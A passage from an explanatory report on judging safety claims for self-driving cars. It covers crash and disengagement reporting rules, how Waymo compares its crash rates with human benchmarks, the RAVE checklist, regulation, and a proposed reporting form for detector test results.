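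Scores under the rubric also depend only on the type of output, so a causal graph with every arrow wrong would still get full marks. The paper's trial used 1,996 real driving clips, one VLA model and seven kinds of image change, such as added fog, blur or brightness. Under the main statistical setting, the causal model connected only three of the seven changes to the car's trajectory, but directly comparing trajectories from the clean and altered clips showed an effect for all seven.

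That simple comparison is an intervention, because the experimenters altered the images themselves. It gives direct evidence that each alteration changed the path, although Priyadershi and colleagues treat it as correlational. It doesn't show the steps in between, which the causal graph was supposed to add.

They also tested whether software could work out which alteration had caused a problem from signals further along in the system. It was right 30.4% of the time, while always naming the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time. On this evidence, automatic diagnosis doesn't yet work in the field that includes the method rated highest for incident investigation.

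### Using explanations in a safety case

An explanation can support a safety case by helping engineers find defects. The near-zero cyclist reading helped them find one even though the car had passed every test. The reading alone didn't prove that the planner was unsafe, because the concept classifier could have been at fault. Engineers also had to examine the planner's inputs and chosen paths. After a repair, they would also need to repeat the encounters while keeping the rule-based backup from hiding a failure. An explanation that looks normal is only weak evidence against a defect.

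Explanations can suggest hypotheses, such as that the car brakes because it wrongly detects a stopped vehicle. To test one, engineers should change the suspected cause, hold everything else fixed and repeat the trial often enough to rule out chance. They should do the same for rival causes. If the explanation is "pedestrian ahead, slowing", they would erase the pedestrian in some trials and change the speed history in others.

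After a crash, the model's recorded text may indicate where investigators should look first, but it can't be relied on to explain why the car acted. In the NVIDIA trial, the text stayed the same in about half of the cases with the largest changes in trajectory. Investigators would need to replay the recorded inputs through the same software version and check whether removing the suspected cause prevents the dangerous action. If they rely on a diagnostic tool, its developer should first test it on failures with known causes and show that it does better than always naming the most common cause.

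## What should a crash or intervention rate be compared with?

Developers can also support a safety claim with data from public roads. Operators of driverless cars publish crash rates, and authorities collect reports of crashes and other incidents. These figures are closer to actual harm than a miss rate or an agreement score. But they depend on the whole vehicle, including its sensors, planner and brakes, and on any remote staff who advise it, so they are only indirect evidence for a claim about one learned component.

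A low crash rate is evidence for the combination of sensors and software that was on the road. If a fleet's camera-based pedestrian detector gets worse after an update, the crash rate may not change if a lidar finds the same pedestrians. The crash rate can also rise while the detector stays the same, for example because a new planner brakes harder and other drivers run into the back of the car. If the supplier sells the same detector to a carmaker that doesn't use lidar, most of the evidence from the first fleet no longer applies.

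### Disengagements in California

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements every year. A disengagement occurred when the automated mode switched off because the technology had failed or the safety driver had to take over to keep the car safe. The last reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

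Suppose two companies have identical software and each meets 100 awkward situations in 100,000 miles. The first tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, and reports 100 disengagements. The second tells them to wait, and reports 20. The second company looks five times better, although its software is the same and its drivers take more risks. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies. The reports also left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and commercial service under a deployment permit.

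California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others will take effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules replace disengagement reports with reports of the events below, as defined in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

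| Event | Definition | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on site or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts the speed by at least 3 m/s, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
| System failure | A malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |

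Companies must also report their mileage and crashes under both types of permit, so the department can turn counts into rates.

The hard-braking threshold depends on a measured deceleration instead of a safety driver's judgement, which removes one problem with disengagements. But a lower rate of hard braking isn't always better, because a car that fails to detect a child doesn't brake for the child. The rate also counts a hard stop for a child the same as a hard stop for a shadow. Companies must state what type of object the car perceived, which would help to separate these two cases if someone also checked whether the object was there. The 35 mph rule leaves out slower streets, including many where people walk.

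The new category of system failures could also be narrower than the old one. A detector that misses a pedestrian against low sun may still be working as designed. If a safety driver brakes for that pedestrian, the company would have reported a disengagement under the old rules, but it may have nothing to report under the new ones unless the department counts the miss as a malfunction. The department could count it, because the definition includes degraded performance.

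### Crashes reported to the federal government

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports under an order described in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order applies to named companies and to crashes in which an automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. It separates automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their ODD, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

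For both types of system, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies to crashes after which a vehicle is towed away. Companies report lesser crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something.

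These thresholds date from June 2025. Before then, scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. A fall in reports since that date may therefore come from the new rules. NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026) that it would keep the order unchanged and planned to write it into regulation. It declined to add near misses because of the reporting burden, and described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects.

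The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. The California State Assembly paper counts 927 crashes reported in 12 months, but calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how far the cars drove. A company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles has five times the crash rate of a company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies do not, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its own study.

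### Matching the roads

A human benchmark is human drivers' crashes divided by the miles they drove, counting only driving that resembles the fleet's. Waymo takes the crashes from police records and the miles from state traffic estimates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses in the areas where it operates, and leaves out motorways.

Road type matters when comparing rates. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 90 million of them on motorways, while human drivers in the same region do only 30% of their driving on motorways.

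| | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet crashes per million miles | Fleet miles | Fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1.0 | 1.2 | 90 million | 108 |
| City streets | 4.0 | 4.8 | 10 million | 48 |
| All roads | 3.1 | 1.56 | 100 million | 156 |

The fleet's overall crash rate is half the human rate, yet it crashes 20% more often than human drivers on each type of road. Its overall rate is lower only because it does more of its driving on motorways, where everyone crashes less. To correct for this, an analyst calculates how many crashes human drivers would have on the fleet's own mix of roads. They would have 90 × 1.0 + 10 × 4.0 = 130, so the fleet's 156 crashes are 20% more than the human figure.

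Waymo applies the same correction to different parts of a city:

benchmark = Σ (share of the fleet's miles in area i × human crash rate in area i)

The choice of baseline matters when a fleet changes where it drives. In the San Francisco study that Scanlon and colleagues describe, such a change raised the baseline risk from below the county average to over 30% above it. Suppose the county average is 4.0 crashes per million miles, and the human rate where the fleet drives rises from 3.6 to 5.2. A fleet rate of 3.8 in the early period would be 5% below the county average but 6% above the local human rate. A fleet rate of 4.4 in the later period would be 10% above the county average but 15% below the local human rate.

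The available data don't allow every such correction. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage estimates are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day. If its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo, while a smaller share would make the comparison favour Waymo.

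### Counting the same crashes

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, while driverless-car companies have to report even minor ones. Analysts can correct for this by raising the crash count for human drivers or lowering the one for driverless cars.

Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 to correct for this raises it by 47%. Across Waymo's cities, the corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between places, so a national estimate may not fit its cities.

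The correction for unreported crashes is less certain when only property is damaged. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The first figure would multiply the human crash rate by 2.5 and the second by 3.3. This is one reason to compare outcomes such as injuries and airbag deployments instead, which are harder to overlook.

IIHS instead lowered the fleet's crash count. Its researchers removed duplicate reports, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was not engaged, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. For example, they counted any crash with an airbag deployment, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left. Of 736 crashes across several companies, only 22% qualified.

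Analysts must also count the same unit for the fleet and for human drivers. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles is about a quarter better than human drivers on that measure, but would look about a third worse if compared with the rate of crashes.

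At 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, a vehicle averages about 300,000 miles between crashes. California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one. An average human driver would probably drive that distance without a reported crash.

### What Waymo's figures show

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmark.

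Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts and 95% Poisson intervals below are calculated from its published reductions. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exactly known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
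| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury reported | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for these differences. The intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong underreporting correction. The serious-injury count is also small enough that a few cases could change the result noticeably. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the count would rise from three to five and the reduction would fall to 91%.

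Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study tests whether the software avoids crashes that humans have had, but not whether it might cause new kinds of crash.

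The percentage reduction reported for a city depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, but its own rates in the two cities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from the human rate, which was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. If the San Francisco benchmark were 30% too high, the reduction there would still be 87%.

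Comparing crashes by type shows where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 96%. But it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes when 169 were expected, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. An engineer could take this as a reason to check whether the cars brake unnecessarily, although the figures don't show how often the Waymo car was struck from behind.

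### Objections to the Waymo comparison

Waymo supplies the mileage, and its employees wrote the studies. Lin and colleagues point out that the company with the best data often has an interest in the result, and they recommend independent replication where feasible. Waymo replies that its papers passed peer review and that anyone can download the data. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute thinks Waymo has driven far enough for accurate comparisons with human crash rates, according to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*.

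The IIHS study is a partial replication because it still relies on Waymo's mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. A Poisson interval for this count puts the reduction between 59% and 75%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count could matter as much as chance. If they had counted 96 crashes instead of 64, the reduction would have been 52%.

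IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But for San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in all police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The two sources don't contradict each other, because they cover different outcomes and periods and build their benchmarks differently. Anyone quoting a figure for San Francisco still has to say which kind of crash it counts.

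Another objection is that robotaxis sometimes drive empty, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt. Waymo's cars carried passengers for only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles they drove in California between 2023 and September 2025. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes that deployed airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

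Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. It says police records don't list such vehicles either, so including these crashes would count them for Waymo but not for human drivers. The exclusion makes the comparison consistent, but if a Waymo car brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash won't appear in Waymo's rate.

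Critics also ask whether the cars are really autonomous, since remote staff sometimes advise them. Waymo answers that its comparison concerns crash rates and that remote assistance has always been part of the design. That is a reasonable defence of the crash rate, but the rate applies to cars with remote assistance, so it would not support a claim about the same software without it.

### Tesla and supervised driving

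Tesla publishes comparisons between miles driven using its driver-assistance system and averages for American traffic. The usual objections to comparing a supervised system this way concern the mix of roads, what counts as a crash and the driver's role.

Drivers choose when to switch assistance on. If they use it mostly on motorways, the comparison has the same fault as the one for the invented fleet above. Separate figures for motorways and other roads would remove much of this problem, though drivers might still switch the system off in heavy rain or at difficult junctions.

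A difference in which crashes are counted can by itself make a company's cars look safer. In Waymo's benchmark, human-driven vehicles have crashes that deploy their own airbags at a rate of 1.06 per million miles. Nationally, vehicles are involved in 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. A company that counted only airbag crashes for its own cars and compared the result with the national police-reported rate would report about two-thirds fewer crashes, even if its cars crashed as often as everyone else's.

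Supervision is harder to correct for. When the system makes a mistake but the driver brakes in time, there is no crash and the mile counts in the system's favour. The figure therefore measures the system and the driver together, and can't show how either would do alone. IIHS also warns that supervising a car is monotonous, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

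Federal crash reports are not enough to compare companies' safety. They lack mileage, and manufacturers may not hear about crashes of privately owned cars. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more, so comparing counts could be unfair to that company.

A better comparison would be between driving with the system on and driving with it off, in the same model of car, on the same types of road and with similar drivers. Even that would support only the claim that supervised driving with the system is safer than driving without it, not that the car could safely drive itself.

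### Choosing the comparator

Suppose a driverless fleet has 2.0 crashes per million miles, and analysts have matched the roads and crash definitions correctly. With invented rates for each comparator, the same fleet supports very different claims:

| Compared with | Crashes per million miles | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the same area | 4.0 | 50% fewer crashes than current traffic |
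| Newer cars with driver assistance | 3.2 | 38% fewer crashes than newer cars |
| Sober, attentive driver | 2.0 | No better than a careful human |
| Previous software version | 1.6 | 25% more crashes than before the update |

Waymo uses the average driver because it wants to measure its effect on current traffic. Scanlon and colleagues call this the "status quo" question, and researchers have asked it about earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it is a modest standard for an automated car. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi might want a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data for this comparison.

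Insurance claims give some idea of how much the result would change if the comparison were with newer cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Comparing with newer cars therefore makes little difference to a fleet with a 90% reduction, but it could eliminate the advantage of a fleet only 15% better than average.

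A crash rate for attentive drivers is harder to calculate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and alert. Scanlon and colleagues describe an approach by Goodall, who used studies of everyday driving to estimate how much risk falls when drivers are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, and adjusted the overall crash rate accordingly. Waymo instead compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. This comparison tests how well the car responds once a conflict begins, but not how often a careful driver would have avoided the conflict altogether, so it can't replace a crash rate per mile.

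The closest comparison for a supplier's new detector is the same vehicle on the same roads with the old detector. But Waymo's published rates mostly pool all its software versions, because smaller groups would contain too few crashes. At its current rate, 10 million miles would produce about seven injury crashes. A version twice as dangerous would produce about 13 over the same distance. But if two equally safe versions drove equal distances and had 20 crashes between them, a gap at least that large, in the same direction, would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Waymo therefore assesses each new version against its own safety criteria before release, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

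## What must be published so that an outsider can check a figure?

Outsiders can argue in detail about Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes the crashes and miles behind it. A brochure that offers only "98% validation coverage" gives them nothing to work with. What a developer has to publish depends on the kind of check:

| Check | What the outsider does | What the developer provides | What it can reveal |
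|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Calculates the figure again from released results | The result of every test case, the counting rules and the exclusions | Arithmetic errors, a wrong denominator, weak slices |
| Repeat | Runs the same test on the same system | The software version, settings, test inputs and correct answers | Wrong labels, results that don't recur |
| Retest | Tests the claim on newly collected cases | Access to the software, the ODD and the rule for choosing cases | Tuning to the old test, conditions the old test left out |

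Recomputing a figure takes little effort and can reveal a lot. SMIRK's published counts, for example, were enough to show how badly the system handled the construction worker. But a recomputed figure depends on the developer's labels. If the testers overlooked a half-hidden pedestrian and the system did too, the released results don't record a miss. An outsider who repeats the test also sees the images and can spot the pedestrian.

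Retesting on new data is a stricter check of a claim. Suppose a developer reports that its detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and an outsider collects 1,000 new encounters in the same ODD and finds 30 misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 30 or more misses would be below one in a million. The published 1% could still be correct for the old test, in which case recomputing the figure or repeating that test would confirm it.

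Nobody can drive the same miles again to check a crash rate. Outsiders can instead recompute the rate from released data or, as IIHS did, sort the crash reports by their own rules. The fleet's later miles can serve as a retest, although its software and routes may have changed by then.

### The RAVE checklist

The most detailed guidance on reporting covers crash-rate studies of driverless fleets. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contains fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE), grouped under three concepts.

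| Concept | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | 1. Make the fleet's crash and exposure data compatible with the benchmark's. 2. Aim for accuracy, but when in doubt understate the fleet's safety. 3. Favour outcomes that researchers can measure directly. 4. Consider adjusting outcome data where raw counts fall short. 5. Quantify uncertainty. |
| Transparency | 6. Cite all data sources. 7. Summarise what both data sets contain. 8. Describe the fleet's deployment. 9. Document every step of the analysis. 10. Document the limitations. |
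| Interpretation | 11. Build on past research and justify the scope. 12. Ask clear, specific questions. 13. Keep conclusions within what the study design supports. 14. Take care when relating minor crashes to severe ones. 15. Give rates as incidents per unit of exposure. |

Under the third of these, the group warns that even a measurable outcome can be biased. A minor bump may damage an automated car's sensors badly enough that it needs towing, while a human driver would have driven on, so counting towed cars can make the automated fleet look less safe than it is.

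The fifteenth concerns companies that report miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

The checklist divides most recommendations into smaller items and marks each as required or recommended. Accounting for differences in exposure is only recommended, and so is specifying which automated system the study evaluated. Both should be required, because a different mix of roads alone can reverse a comparison.

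Seven of the fifteen authors worked for developers: four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics. The others came from insurers, IIHS, universities and a German crash-research institute. Developers benefit from rules that their own studies already satisfy, but the advice to understate a fleet's safety works against their interests.

A bigger limitation is that the checklist doesn't require anyone to release data. Researchers must describe their method well enough for someone with the same data to replicate the study, and Scanlon and colleagues accept that some data will stay private. A study can therefore satisfy every item even if no outsider can recompute its result.

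### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues proposed a more general scheme in September 2026. Their "evaluation contract" is a statement of what has to be true before data from a deployed system can support a comparison. It is meant to prevent four mismatches:

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | What the contract must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The event counted doesn't represent the ability claimed | The ability, and why the event is a measure of it |
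| Exposure | The count ignores how many chances the event had to occur | The denominator |
| Domain | The data come from other conditions than the claim covers | The conditions and places to which the claim applies |
| Data capture | Logging and reporting practices change the count | How the company records, classifies and releases events |

Suppose a supplier claims that its detector is safe around children because the cars using it had only two incidents with children last year. Under the contract, the supplier would have to say whether a late detection counts as an incident, whether the cars drove near schools, how many children they encountered, and how anyone would have noticed a child the detector missed.

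Lin and colleagues want evaluators to start with the claim and then decide what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data exist. This affects engineering before launch, because nobody can later recover the number of encounters if the cars didn't record it.

The fourth mismatch is also a governance problem, because the operator usually holds the best data and has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would keep operators involved but require them to disclose their definitions, methods and limitations. The four researchers work at universities and report no fleet of their own, so they have less at stake in any particular crash rate. They present the contract as a concept and haven't tried it on a real evaluation.

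### What Waymo's researchers ask for

In their December 2025 paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo call on developers to release their mileage whether or not a government requires it. They also want details of where and when the cars drove, and the severity and type of each crash.

They also want evaluators to publish their benchmarks in advance, ideally before the fleet has driven many miles. Evaluators would list the research questions, data sources, crash outcomes, corrections for different driving conditions, and how many miles the study needs for a statistically significant result. This is meant to stop companies from running many analyses and reporting only the flattering ones. If a fleet is no better than human drivers, and an analyst tests 20 independent crash types with a 5% chance of a false improvement in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will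 look like an improvement.

Evaluators should also choose and justify the reporting window, the period or mileage a figure covers, before they analyse the data. The window could cover a single software version, a fixed number of miles, the most recent miles or everything the fleet has ever driven. Suppose a fleet has 70 injury crashes in its first 100 million miles, and a new software version then has 14 in the next 10 million. The new version's rate is twice as high, but the all-time rate rises by only 9%. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing several windows for this reason.

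All five authors work at Waymo, which already releases its mileage, so their main demand applies in practice to its competitors. They also write that wider recognition of the technology's benefits would speed up its adoption, which would help Waymo's business. The proposals are still sound, and they would make Waymo's own figures easier to challenge. But they cover crashes on the road and don't include releasing the test results of a detector or planner. The same is true of the RAVE checklist. It helped to prompt work on an ISO specification for crash studies (TS 25536), which is still at an early stage.

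### What the law requires

Developers already submit a good deal of evidence to authorities, but most of the duties described below don't require them to publish it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it collects, but the reports don't include mileage.

Before selling a vehicle in the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official confirmation that the vehicle type meets the rules. A review of vehicle testing led by Fernández Llorca (2025) at the European Commission's research centre explains that older regulations required a vehicle to pass a test only under a few set conditions. Newer ones, including Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving, set requirements for a whole range of conditions. Authorities can buy and retest production vehicles, and manufacturers must monitor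 their automated systems in service and report on their safety. The review describes authorities sharing information with each other but doesn't mention a duty to publish a component's test results.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and record-keeping, will apply to cars only when the Commission writes them into vehicle legislation. Fernández Llorca notes that someone will also have to define which of a car's AI systems count as safety components.

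On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other tests are credible, and demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also report on its performance after launch and equip vehicles to record safety data for oversight. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules don't cover driver assistance, so they don't apply to a brake like SMIRK.

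WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but an official at the UN working party gave January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under one of the two agreements that contain the rules, a car approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks, so people there will depend on evidence that perhaps only a foreign authority has examined. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. Neither news report mentions a duty to make the evidence public.

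The United Kingdom backed the UN rules and also has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act creates an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles and lets the government demand safety information from the companies responsible for them, but it leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

### How far firms follow ISO/PAS 8800

A developer might point to ISO/PAS 8800 instead of publishing its evidence. None of the laws just described makes the specification compulsory, and there is little evidence on how widely firms use it.

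*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis written at Chalmers University of Technology with IBM, draws on interviews with 12 industry professionals and researchers, and later with six more who assessed its recommendations. Some interviewees knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. One reason was that they have no legal duty to do so. Another was that its requirements will probably change in later editions, so a company that conforms now may have to redo the work.

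Many participants had no practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, so their accounts of compliance problems often concern the older ISO 26262. One said of its requirements, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." The same participant said that a company can't produce a full safety case for each of thousands of software updates. These are one person's views, and most interviewees in the first round worked in Sweden, so the study can't be used to estimate an adoption rate for the industry. But it suggests that a bare claim of conformity is weak evidence. Outsiders who want to check such a claim also have to buy the standard to see what it requires.

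An independent assessor could give such a claim more substance. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) work through an example assessment of a component that estimates a battery's charge. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model and ISO 26262 to the conventional parts around it. The assessor asks whether the training data were representative and remain valid over time, and looks for test results, such as how the model responds to disturbed sensor readings. The researchers say the assessor would also need ISO 21448 for a component that relies on cameras.

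### A one-page reporting form

The form below combines these proposals, and no standards body has adopted or tested it. It starts with the claim itself, as the evaluation contract does. Most of the rows on counting and comparison come from the RAVE checklist, and the rows on data access and review come from the Waymo paper. The rows on slices and known gaps show where the evidence is thin, which an average would hide. Austroads' *Guidelines for the Evaluation and Reporting of Automated Vehicle Trials* (2023) offer a precedent for a standard form, a report template with headings for the technology, the ODD and the results.

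| Field | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that the figure should support |
| Version | The software and hardware tested |
| ODD | The roads, speeds, weather and light that the claim covers |
| Event | What counts as a success or failure |
| Denominator | The number and type of cases: objects, frames, encounters or miles |
| Sampling rule | How the testers chose the cases, and when they fixed the choice |
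| Exclusions | Cases left out, with the number and reason |
| Baseline | The result for chance, a simple program, an earlier version or human drivers |
| Interval | The statistical uncertainty, allowing for related cases |
| Results by slice | The count and result for each important condition |
| Known gaps | Conditions with few or no tests, and claims the test can't support |
| Data access | What anyone can download, and what an assessor can see or run |
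| Reviewer | Who checked the figure, what they examined and who paid them |

### The supplier's three claims, rewritten

Suppose the imaginary supplier fills in this form for each of the three figures in its brochure. All the numbers are invented. All three forms cover version 4.2 of the detector on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or rain. For each figure, anyone can download the result of each test case, and a test laboratory paid by the supplier has seen the full lists and recordings and has run the software.

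| Field | "95% edge-case coverage" | "90% agreement with expert explanations" | "98% validation coverage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claim | The detector handles 171 of 200 listed edge cases | The stated reason matches an expert's in 90% of brakings | 98% of written requirements have a test |
| Event | It finds the pedestrian in time in all 20 simulated runs of a case | Model and expert choose the same one of 12 reasons | The supplier has completed at least one test |
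| Denominator | 200 entries | 600 braking events | 250 requirements |
| Sampling rule | Every entry on list 3, fixed on 1 March | Random draw from test drives, April to June | Every requirement |
| Exclusions | None; untested entries count as not handled | 14 events with damaged recordings | None |
| Baseline | Version 4.1 handled 158 | Always answering "vehicle ahead": 78%; a second expert: 91% | Version 4.1: 96% |
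| Interval | None, as this is a full count | 87% to 92% | None, as this is a full count |
| Results by slice | Day 112 of 120; night 59 of 80 | Pedestrians and cyclists 39 of 60; all others 501 of 540 | Pedestrian requirements 76 of 80; all others 169 of 170 |
| Known gaps | 10 entries untested, all in heavy rain at night | No test of whether the reason caused the braking | 5 requirements untested; 12 of those tested failed |

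The supplier has to withdraw its claim of "95% edge-case coverage". The 95% came from testing 190 of the 200 entries, but the phrase suggests a share of all edge cases, which nobody can check. The new claim gives 85.5% for a fixed list. Outsiders can recompute that figure, and the laboratory can repeat the simulations. Even a case that the detector handles in all 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14%, so the claim covers only performance in those runs, not on the road.

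The supplier can keep the 90% agreement figure in its brochure if it prints the baselines beside it. The model does 12 percentage points better than a program that always gives the same answer, and about as well as the second expert. But when the car brakes for pedestrians or cyclists, the model matches the expert only 65% of the time, with an interval of 52% to 76%. Outsiders can recompute all of these figures from the published labels, and a new panel of experts could repeat the test by labelling new events. If the brochure also suggests that the text explains why the car braked, the supplier must withdraw that claim until it has run tests that change the suspected cause.

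The 98% is correct as the share of requirements that have a test. Anyone can recompute it from the test log, but only someone who has read the requirements can judge whether they leave out something important. The supplier should report the 12 failed tests next to the 98%. It should also drop the word "validation", because testing against written requirements is verification.

### Secrecy, privacy, tuning and cost

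Most of the form contains little that a rival could use, although developers can object that publishing it gives away trade secrets. A rival can't work out the network's parameters or training data from a count of pedestrians missed at night, for example. The lists of requirements and edge cases are more sensitive, since they may reflect years of engineering experience. The supplier above therefore shows them only to the laboratory.

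Companies can also pool their data. Scanlon and colleagues describe the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which the US government studies driver assistance with carmakers that hold nearly 70% of the American market. An intermediary, the MITRE Corporation, handles the data and protects the companies' identities. The partnership has produced unusually detailed findings about driver assistance as a whole, but pooled results don't let an outsider check one manufacturer's claim.

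Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing raw data. A detailed GPS record can show where a passenger lives, and street images contain people who never agreed to appear in a test set. Waymo instead releases its mileage as totals for small map areas, which is enough to correct for differences between neighbourhoods. But a total for each area doesn't show how much of the driving took place at night unless the operator also divides it by time of day. For images, the developer can publish each case's result and labels, and let approved researchers view the recordings under supervision.

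Publishing a test set also makes it easier to tune a system to it. Fernández Llorca warns that developers could tune a car to react to standard test dummies but not to pedestrians with different clothing and appearance. An assessor can prevent some of this by publishing the rule for choosing test cases but not the cases. Nobody else can repeat a secret test, so the assessor should release each set once it is no longer in use. The assessor should also limit how many times a developer can take the test, since developers can use repeated attempts to tune to it.

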